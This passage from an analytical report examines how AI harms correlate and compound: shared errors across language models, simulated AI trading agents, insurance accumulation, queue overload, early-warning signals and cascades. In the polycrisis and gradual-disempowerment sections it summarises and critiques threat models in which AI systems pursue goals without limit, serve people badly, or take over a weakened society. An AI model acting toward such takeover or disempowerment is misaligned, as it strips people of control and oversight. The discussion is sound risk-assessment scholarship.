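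By mid-2007, 37,000 of these structured securities had the top rating in the United States alone. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. During 2007, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the claims it had rated on pools of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those it had originally rated AAA. One reason was that the agencies misjudged dependence, which was particularly dangerous because dependence mattered most for the claims that looked safest. The agencies could also be wrong about default rates, and they had an incentive to please the banks that paid them.

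Layers of safeguards against AI harm have the same structure as the senior claim. If a court uses three checks for forged documents, and each independently misses 10% of them, only 0.1% of forgeries should get past all three. The misses may not be independent if all three checks use language models.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 language models and the other from 349. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the 71-model set, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but actual pairs agreed 60% of the time. In the 349-model set, where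 most questions had nine wrong answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Both studies tested models that are now old. If the pattern has continued, the much more accurate models of late 2026 may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of those mistakes in common.

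Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real résumés, in which each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them was correct. But the result shows how an unfair judgement shared by many models could exclude the same person from a whole job market, even if no two employers use the same product.

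*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. A more basic problem is that good forecasters are surprised by the same events. If two perfect forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both will be wrong by the same amount, and their errors will be perfectly correlated even though neither has a flaw. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence of shared defects than they seem.

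Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tested a similar explanation, that models fail together on multiple-choice questions because some questions are hard for all of them. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median pair of models scored 0.498 on a scale where 0 means that their errors overlap no more than their individual error rates would suggest. After accounting for estimates of how hard each question was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones, Zinner found that the median remaining correlation between models was −0.018, or practically zero.

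This is a serious objection to treating raw agreement as proof that models share hidden flaws. It is weaker against Kim and colleagues' measure, because difficulty explains why two models are both wrong but not why they choose the same wrong answer. However, a question with one especially tempting wrong answer could explain that too. Zinner could compare only about 4% of the possible pairs of models, because the rest had not answered enough of the same questions, and the published data do not allow outsiders to repeat every part of the analysis. When Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten models, a small amount of dependence between models from different families remained after the adjustment.

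Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on what the estimate is for. A test of whether models share a hidden flaw should adjust for it, but an estimate of how many offices will give bad advice on the same day should not, because difficulty is itself a common cause of errors. If a new tax rule confuses every model, ten offices with ten different models may all give the wrong advice, and their customers will be harmed just as much as if the models shared a flaw.

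Shared inputs can also make models fail together. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. The test was deliberately harsh and does not show how often such conflicts arise in practice. The evidence on giving every model the same false information was less clear, since the more recent models showed no definite effect. Zinner had predicted that giving models different sources of evidence would do more to keep them from failing together than replacing one model with another, but the results contradicted this.

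### A simulated market of AI advisers

Even when models share errors, the largest losses may coincide for other reasons. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage money for large numbers of clients. Each agent relies on one of a few AI providers. The agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, chooses how much of each to hold, checks the risk and trades. The simulation bases share prices on real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades then push those prices up or down.

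Many of the agents also follow automatic safety rules. Half of them sell shares when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their exposure when a client's portfolio has fallen by 15%. These sales lower prices and raise volatility, which can lead other agents to sell. The agents can therefore act alike because they share a model, use the same data, or have safety rules that respond to the same events.

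Kohli first calculates how much diversity of opinion such a market has. If r is the average correlation between the views of two clients' agents, then N agents are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent decision-makers. As N grows, this approaches a limit of 1/r, so adding more clients eventually makes no difference. The correlation is

r = (1 − h) · (c + (1 − c) · H)

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from clients' personal circumstances, and c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all AI models. H measures concentration in the market for models. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms.

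Kohli calculates H as 0.66 from September 2026 figures, when one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot usage. Earlier research on how similarly AI models trade suggests that c is about 0.48. With h at 0.4, the correlation is 0.49, so millions of clients would be equivalent to only about two independent investors. Among businesses, where the market is less concentrated, they would be equivalent to 2.7. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise this number only to 3.5, because their models would still trade in similar ways.

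In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that adding more agents that use the same model does not dilute their common exposure to it. But the figure of two investors is less certain than its inputs suggest, because h is assumed. If only 20% of the variation came from personal circumstances, the limit would be about 1.5 investors, and if 90% did, it would be about 12.

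Using more AI providers did not reduce market-wide falls in the simulation. Kohli measured the drop in the overall market that the agents' own trading would cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The drop was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market. The table shows how this drop changed under different remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No detectable change |
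| Much more personalised advice | 6% larger |
| Random variation added to agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
| Spreading trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different safety-rule settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Limits on agents' total trading under stress | 27% to 59% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Having more providers did not help because an agent that favors one company usually sells shares in another to buy it. Shared preferences therefore crowd investors into the same few shares without making the whole market fall. A market-wide fall requires many agents to reduce their holdings at the same time, which the safety rules make them do. Each rule protects the client who uses it but becomes dangerous when a large part of the market follows it at once.

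The number of providers did matter when one of them failed. Kohli gave all the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false information, the market fell by about 1.2% whether or not one provider dominated. Using several models therefore protects well against a fault in one of them, but not against false information that reaches them all.

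In 240 simulated economies with varied settings, an assessor who measured only provider concentration would have missed most of the danger of market-wide falls. Concentration did not help predict the size of later falls. An index that combined the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in their size.

Combining the three successful remedies produced reductions of 59% to 70% across 14 sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. But the simulation covers only 20 large companies and leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell. Its agents also follow fixed rules instead of running on real language models. If future agents use a language model to decide when to sell, the choice of model and the safety rule will no longer be separate, and using more providers might help more than it did in the simulation.

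Evidence on whether AI advice diversifies investors' portfolios is mixed. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026), customers of an American wealth platform who adopted an AI assistant moved 7.6 percentage points more of their investment into index funds relative to individual shares, which made their portfolios better diversified. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several language models for stock recommendations and got undiversified portfolios that favoured large companies, recent winners and firms in the news. Both results could make investors more alike, since they may hold the same broad funds or buy the same popular shares. Neither study measured whether investors would sell together in a crisis.

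### Shared suppliers

A shared supplier is usually a simpler common cause than a shared way of thinking, because when the supplier fails, everything that depends on it stops working at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million computers worldwide. The fault did not involve AI, but AI products can depend on shared suppliers in the same way.

Suppose a hospital buys two AI transcription services so that it can use one when the other fails, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down for about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider that they both use, both will be down for about 44 hours a year, roughly 50 times as long. Nuclear engineers account for shared causes of failure in backup equipment by estimating what fraction of a component's failures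 would also disable its backup.

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, published in November 2026 by the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group, distinguishes shared suppliers ("concentration") from shared behaviour ("correlation") (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Two products with no supplier in common may still fail in similar ways because they use similar data, designs or decision rules. This is harder to detect because the systems appear to be running normally. For example, two lenders might wrongly refuse the same kind of customer for months.

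The report sorts AI risks by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The risks range from limited losses with clear causes, which ordinary insurance can in principle cover, to systemic losses whose causes and scale are very hard to determine in advance. A risk's classification can change as adoption grows or controls improve. For example, a fault that is a minor nuisance when ten firms use a product may become systemic when ten thousand do.

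The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report examines possible vulnerabilities and does not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The report is therefore good evidence of what worries a large insurer, but it cannot supply a value for ρ.

It recommends mapping dependencies beyond a company's direct suppliers and testing whether important work can continue without them. Such a map would have shown the hospital that the cloud provider was shared. It would be less useful against correlation, since a list of suppliers does not show whether two models make the same mistakes. To find that out, a company would have to give both models the same difficult cases and compare their answers.

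### How insurers treat accumulation

Insurers have a financial reason to care about common causes, because their business relies on most customers not claiming at the same time. They call the build-up of many claims from a single cause "accumulation".

The one-factor model shows why accumulation worries insurers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If claims are independent and it has $20 million available, it will run out in only about 0.15% of years. With a latent correlation of 0.2, it will run out about one year in seven, even though each customer's risk is the same. To cover its claims in 99 years out of 100, it would need about $75 million. That extra capital costs money, so accumulation can make insurance expensive or unavailable even when the average loss is small.

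Insurers limit accumulation from natural disasters by spreading their customers geographically, since an earthquake in Chile does not damage houses in Norway. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, and that existing catastrophe models are poorly suited to estimating them, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) also treats reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of accumulation.

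The claims may also fall under different types of policy. One faulty model could lead to a data breach, a lawsuit over bad advice and a factory shutdown, which an insurer may cover through separate departments. Global Reinsurance reports that losses could build up across cyber, liability and business interruption insurance. If each department compares only its own exposure with its own limit, the insurer can miss the total, much as an AI developer can when it assesses each category of risk separately.

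Another problem is that many policies don't mention AI. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns companies about "silent AI risk", which arises when gaps, exclusions or ambiguous wording leave it unclear whether a policy would pay. Its guide for risk managers advises them to check, among other things, whether a policy excludes losses from algorithms and how it treats the failure of an outside supplier. An insurer with ambiguous policies doesn't know its accumulation, because it can't tell how many claims it would have to pay.

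Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that the cyber insurers QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. The market has not withdrawn from AI risk altogether, but a company may have one policy that covers an AI failure and another that does not.

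An exclusion protects the insurer without reducing the harm. If a shared model fails, the losses fall on the companies that used it or on their customers, who may all be short of money at the same time. Zurich and St. Gallen suggest that the largest losses may need arrangements between governments and insurers, like those that already exist for terrorism and natural disasters. They also treat rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. These signs are ambiguous because premiums also rise when insurers are unsure how to price something new.

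Insurers could also help assessors estimate dependence between harms. Incident databases rarely record which model or cloud provider was involved in a harm, but an insurer can ask before it pays a claim. If insurers recorded this information consistently and pooled it, an assessor could see whether claims that looked unrelated had the same source. The pooled data would still exclude harms that nobody insures, including most of the extra work that AI creates for courts.

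## Harms that draw on the same capacity to respond

Harms with no common cause can still make each other worse if the same people have to deal with them. A judge who spends more hours on machine-drafted complaints has fewer left for disputes over faked recordings. How much this matters depends largely on how busy the judge already was.

### Waiting times in a busy system

The simplest model is a queue with one clerk, who handles cases one at a time as they arrive. If s is the average time the clerk spends on a case and u is the share of the clerk's capacity in use, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

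T = s / (1 − u)

This is exact when cases arrive completely at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are long. The clerk's spare capacity is 1 − u. Suppose a new stressor takes up 3% of the clerk's capacity. If the clerk was idle, u rises from 0 to 3% and cases take about 3% longer. If the clerk was busy 87% of the time, spare capacity falls from 13% to 10% and cases take 30% longer.

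Two stressors can therefore interact without any link between them. In the table, each stressor uses 5% of capacity, and the average case needs one hour of work.

| Capacity already in use | Hours per case before | With one stressor | With both | Sum of the two separate increases | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
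| 85% | 6.67 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 6.67 | 13.33 |

An assessor who studies each stressor separately and adds the results gets almost the right answer for the quiet office, but only half the true increase for the busy one. A third stressor of the same size would bring the busy office to 100% of its capacity, and its queue would keep growing until the workload fell or capacity rose.

Busier offices also take longer to recover from a disruption. If an office closes for a week while work keeps arriving, it can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity, which takes u / (1 − u) weeks, where u is the share of capacity it normally uses. An office that is normally 50% busy catches up in one week, but one that is 90% busy needs nine. If something else goes wrong during those nine weeks, the new problem adds to what is left of the old one.

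Timing matters as well as volume. In 1961, the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for a wider range of queues, in which the average wait before the clerk starts on a case is

wait ≈ u / (1 − u) × (a + b) / 2 × s

The term a measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and b measures how much handling times vary (each is the variance divided by the square of the mean). Completely random arrivals have an a of 1. If b is also 1 and cases start arriving in bursts that raise a to 3, the average wait doubles, even though the clerk's total work stays the same. A common cause that makes small harms arrive together can therefore overload an office that could have coped with the same harms spread over a year.

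Real institutions can avoid these delays by dealing with urgent cases first, paying for overtime or spending less time on each case. Some applicants also give up, which shortens the queue. An office with many interchangeable staff can run closer to full capacity before waits become long. The federal courts kept up their usual pace despite the extra filings. They may have had slack, or judges may have given each motion less attention, which a measure of delay would not detect.

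The formula also shows how much AI could help. If software let a clerk who is busy 90% of the time work 10% faster, the average case would take five hours instead of ten. Near full capacity, small gains matter as much as small losses, so an assessor who counts only the extra load from AI could predict longer delays when AI would shorten them.

### Overload and fatigue

Some of the best evidence that overload harms people comes from hospitals. Simon Jones and colleagues (2022) studied more than five million patients admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. They estimated one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who reached a ward six to eight hours after arriving, compared with those who got there sooner. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the result. But it suggests that anything that fills a hospital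 can harm patients who are there for unrelated reasons.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the Covid-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom as an example. The pandemic took up large amounts of governmental, medical and scientific effort, and at its peaks the health system had little capacity to spare. Bales also cites research by Ingham and colleagues on disaster fatigue, in which a series of disasters wears down a society's resilience. People become defeatist and institutions work less well, so a society may fail to use resources it still has.

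Both examples involve large, obvious emergencies. It is unclear whether frequent small cases of fraud, bad paperwork and fake images tire people in the same way, or whether people get used to them. Repeated crises can also leave a country better prepared. After a deadly outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in 2015, South Korea changed its rules for approving tests in an emergency. In 2020 it was testing widely for Covid-19 within weeks of its first case.

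### When harms weaken the response to other harms

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact so that together they do more damage than they would separately. Bales's argument that AI could cause one has three claims:

- **HARMS:** AI will cause harm in several ways that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
- **INTERACTION:** together, these will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
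- **CATASTROPHE:** the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The first claim includes the word "useful" because it is otherwise unclear what counts as one risk. Disinformation, for example, could be divided into Monday's and Tuesday's, but the division would teach us nothing. Bales's candidates include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and biological weapons, so not all of them are small. The argument also assumes that power initially stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. It therefore does not start from a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

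For the second claim, Bales looks for ways in which some harms would reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others, rather than examining the harms in pairs. The table lists the four ways Bales describes alongside effects that could increase that capacity.

| How AI could reduce response capacity | Why | A possible offsetting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the social contract | Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state | Higher productivity and new kinds of work raise demand for labour |
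| Exhausting capacity | Dealing with some harms uses up the staff and money needed for others | AI makes government and infrastructure more capable |
| Inaction by elites | Wealthy people can buy protection, so they notice less and have less reason to act | A dramatic accident prompts careful regulation, which also reduces other harms |
| Degrading public knowledge | People believe false things, distrust good sources and cannot agree on what to do | AI helps to detect and counter disinformation |

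Bales also raises the offsetting effects, mostly in footnotes, but deliberately sets them aside. The paper is about scenarios in which things go badly wrong, where Bales expects the harmful effects to dominate. NASA engineers similarly study how a mission could fail without arguing that it will. Focusing on failure is a reasonable way to choose what to investigate, but it cannot show how likely a polycrisis is. Bales accepts that judging the model would also require judging whether AI's benefits would prevent the harms.

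Exhaustion of capacity is the best supported of the four, because it requires only that a busy institution gets more work. The effect of inequality on the state is much less certain. For this effect, Bales relies on historical theories by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, which differ in many details. The possibility of protective regulation is a serious objection, but the difficulty Vredenburgh raised about bans on dangerous AI applies here too, since gradual harm may never produce the accident that prompts action.

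Bales gives no figures for these interactions. The queue example suggests that they add almost nothing in an institution with plenty of spare capacity, but more than the separate effects combined in one that is nearly full. INTERACTION may therefore hold for emergency departments in winter but not for most offices.

Bales describes the argument for the third claim as speculative. The argument includes three paths to catastrophe: a few people or states gain lasting control, competing groups hand most decisions to AI systems that serve human interests badly, or a weakened society fails to stop an AI takeover. A court system or health service could fail without any of these if the first two claims are true and it has too little spare capacity.

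### From weaker resilience to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related argument about how small harms develop over time. Under the accumulative hypothesis, which Vredenburgh used against the survival stories, the damage builds up in steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, each of which may be minor.
2. The disruptions spread through particular connections between economic, political and military systems.
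3. They amplify one another as they spread.
4. The accumulated damage makes society less able to correct itself, so a new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to lead to repairs.
5. Once society is fragile enough, a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices as entry points. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, people who already distrust one another riot, governments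 are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario shows what each step might look like, but it is not a forecast, and Kasirzadeh attaches no probabilities to it. It also illustrates the fifth step poorly, because the hypothesis is that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, and simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy one. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the collapse is due to the earlier accumulated harms. A better test would apply the same ordinary shock, such as a one-day blackout in one country, to a strong society and a weakened one and compare the results.

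One of the two objections Kasirzadeh responds to is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. The objection has much less force against a weaker version of the hypothesis, also mentioned in the paper, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity survives.

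The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions and their effects on each other. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring and simulations are needed. But she acknowledges in a footnote that researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedback, and that it is uncertain how different kinds of feedback interact. Steps three and four, on which the argument depends most, are therefore still unmeasured.

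### When institutions need people less

Institutions could also have plenty of capacity but less reason to use it for ordinary people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could cause this without a sudden disaster or a power-seeking AI system.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, for example, has to keep them reasonably content.

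The next premise is that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. Companies that keep human staff will then lose business to those that do not, and states will face similar pressure from rival states. As institutions depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also be better than people at following incentives that already lead to bad outcomes, such as the incentive to profit from addiction.

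Finally, these changes reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet even basic needs. The paper also appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view.

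*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described very rough critique, accepts much of this but disputes who would lose. It argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People with money would still decide which cultural products succeeded. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and could ask truthful AI advisers for help. The critique concludes that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. Its rough guess is that the first outcome is about a tenth as likely as either of the others.

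Defenders can reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people without wages have nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing it. Formal authority can also lose its practical power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example supports both sides, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through changes that went unnoticed.

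Whether a small elite keeps its power matters a great deal for humanity's long-term future, but less for whether institutions would respond to harm. If a government no longer needed most of its citizens, their courts and hospitals could decline whether or not that elite stayed in control. It is harder to assess whether a government would neglect people it did not need. Many countries support pensioners and people with severe disabilities, although the economy does not depend on their work. But these groups vote and have relatives who work, so their position may not show how a government would treat a whole population it did not need.

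Evidence about individuals cannot settle this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, such as when a user forms a distorted view of reality or makes value judgements that are not really their own. It treats the process Kulveit and colleagues describe as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment. A rise in one would not necessarily mean a rise in the other, since a person can rely heavily on an assistant and still have a vote that counts.

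### Adaptation and resistance

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues imagine a passive society. In their scenarios, feedback only makes things worse, people hardly organise against what is happening, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. But people have organised against new technology before. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The European Union, the United States and China also regulate AI very differently, so it is unlikely to spread in the same way everywhere.

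Jedlička's criticism about feedback is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and the fourth step of the argument is that society's ability to correct itself declines, which assumes it had some to begin with. But Jedlička is right that neither paper explains in detail why resistance would fail. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt.

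Resistance would not necessarily make society safer. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the use of machinery, and severe conflict takes up the time of police, courts and politicians. Jedlička expects that the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI. He calls such a break a "social singularity". His objection therefore counts more against the claim that decline would be smooth and unopposed than against the claim that the overall risk is high.

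Institutions can also adapt without conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, which is a substantial reason to be cautious about predictions of catastrophe. How well and how soon institutions will adapt to AI is uncertain. The rough critique of gradual disempowerment adds that slow problems leave time to understand them and respond, possibly with AI's help.

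This reassurance depends on people noticing the problem. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give three reasons why they may not. A gradual change has no striking moment that draws attention to it. Its cause is hard to establish, since someone who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. Measuring it also requires choosing an outcome, a period and a comparison group, which a test of a single answer does not. Li and colleagues do not treat repeated use as harmful in itself, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions.

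The queue gives another reason why a slow problem may leave less time to respond than it seems to. If a court's load grows by one percentage point a month, it takes ten months to go from 50% to 60%, and the average time per case rises only from 2 hours to 2.5. In the ten months it takes to go from 85% to 95%, the average rises from 6.7 hours to 20. Under steady pressure, delays can stay mild for years and then become severe within months, which may be less time than it takes to hire or train a judge.

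### Statistical warning signs

If a society or institution can lose resilience before it visibly fails, a way to detect the loss would be useful. Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to detect such losses by looking for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches some kinds of tipping point. The office that was 90% busy similarly took longer to clear its backlog.

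Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, explain how researchers measure this. Suppose yₙ is how far a system is from its normal state in week n, such as the number of cases by which a court's backlog exceeds its usual level. In the simplest model,

yₙ₊₁ = φ · yₙ + eₙ

where eₙ is that week's random shock and φ is the share of the previous week's disturbance that remains. If half of a disturbance disappears each week, φ is 0.5. If only a tenth does, φ is 0.9. As the system loses stability, φ approaches 1, and successive weeks look more alike. Fluctuations also grow, because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. For shocks of the same size, the variance is nearly four times as large when φ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Researchers therefore look for rising autocorrelation (similarity between one measurement and the next) and rising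 variance.

The method assumes that conditions change slowly and push a stable state towards the point where it loses stability, that random shocks are small and simple, that there is enough good data, and that the trend is consistent enough to project forwards. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that if any of these assumptions fails, the method can miss events or raise false alarms, and that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets them.

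Some evidence from human societies is encouraging. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used eight centuries of annual records of building activity in what is now the south-western United States. The societies there went through five major transformations in beliefs, social practices and architecture, and signs of declining resilience preceded four of them. But five events is a small sample, and the researchers already knew when each had happened. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, an earlier study of the same region, notes that social scientists rarely carry out such tests.

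Results from nature are mixed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the food web approached a sudden change. But O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

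A recent study of honeybees shows that a plausible warning signal can fail in practice. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each early-warning indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing colony as more at risk than a surviving one. Guessing would score 0.5.

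| Indicator | Score with daily averages | Score with 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Neither sign of slowing down did much better than guessing, and both sometimes did worse. Falling average temperature did best but was still a poor alarm. With the 20-minute data and a threshold chosen from the same ten hives, it went off in all ten, whether or not the colony collapsed. With daily averages, it missed two of the five collapsing colonies and still went off in every surviving one. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies approaching collapse. A year of simulated data gave no reliable signal, and even under ideal conditions a signal took about 1,600 days to emerge, far longer than a beekeeper could wait.

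Such signs can mislead in several ways. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show them even though no tipping point is near. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with many interacting parts, the signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds that when one system drives another, warning is sometimes possible for the first but not for the second.

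A genuine warning may also precede an improvement. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students practising mathematics, found that nearly 78% of those with early signs later had a major change in their results. Slower recovery shows that the current state is becoming less stable, but not what will replace it. A court's recovery could slow before either a breakdown or a successful reform.

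False alarms are a particular problem when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 public offices will fail next year, and a test detects 80% of them but also raises an alarm for 10% of the healthy ones. It will produce 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one in 13 will be right. The test could still be useful if the response is cheap. A $10,000 inspection after every alarm would be worthwhile if each correct alarm led to preventing a failure that costs more than about $134,000. But if the response is to close the office or ban a product, false alarms would do more damage, and people might stop believing the correct ones. This is why Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning system should cover a fixed period and suit the costs of the decisions people will base on it.

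AI harms do not fit the method's assumptions well. Pueblo builders left 800 years of records, but general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. New models arrive suddenly instead of adding pressure slowly and steadily, and offices keep changing their procedures in response. An assessor who found rising variance in court backlogs would have trouble telling whether it came from a loss of resilience or a new filing rule.

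Direct measurements are likely to be more useful. In the hives, plain average temperature did better than either sign of slowing down, and Proverbio and colleagues recommend measuring a colony's strength directly where possible. An assessor could record how much of a court's judges' time is in use and how long the court takes to clear its backlog after a known interruption, such as a filing outage. If recovery takes longer with each outage of the same length, the court has less spare capacity for the next stressor, whether or not it is near a tipping point.

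## Cascades from small failures

A small failure can also cause other parts of a system to fail. For example, if an outage in a court's filing system makes lawyers miss deadlines, they will ask judges for extensions, and hearings that depended on those filings may have to move. Most of the harm in such a cascade comes from the later failures, so an assessor needs to estimate how far the first one will spread.

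### How many failures follow the first

The simplest model of a cascade is called a branching process. Each failure causes λ (lambda) further failures on average, each of those causes λ more, and so on. A single failure therefore leads to an expected total of

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + ... = 1 / (1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. If λ is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and a real cascade may continue until the system runs out of parts. The table below also assumes that the number of failures each one directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of random events.

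| λ | Expected total | Median total | Chance of stopping at the first failure | Chance of more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 61% | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 37% | 7% |

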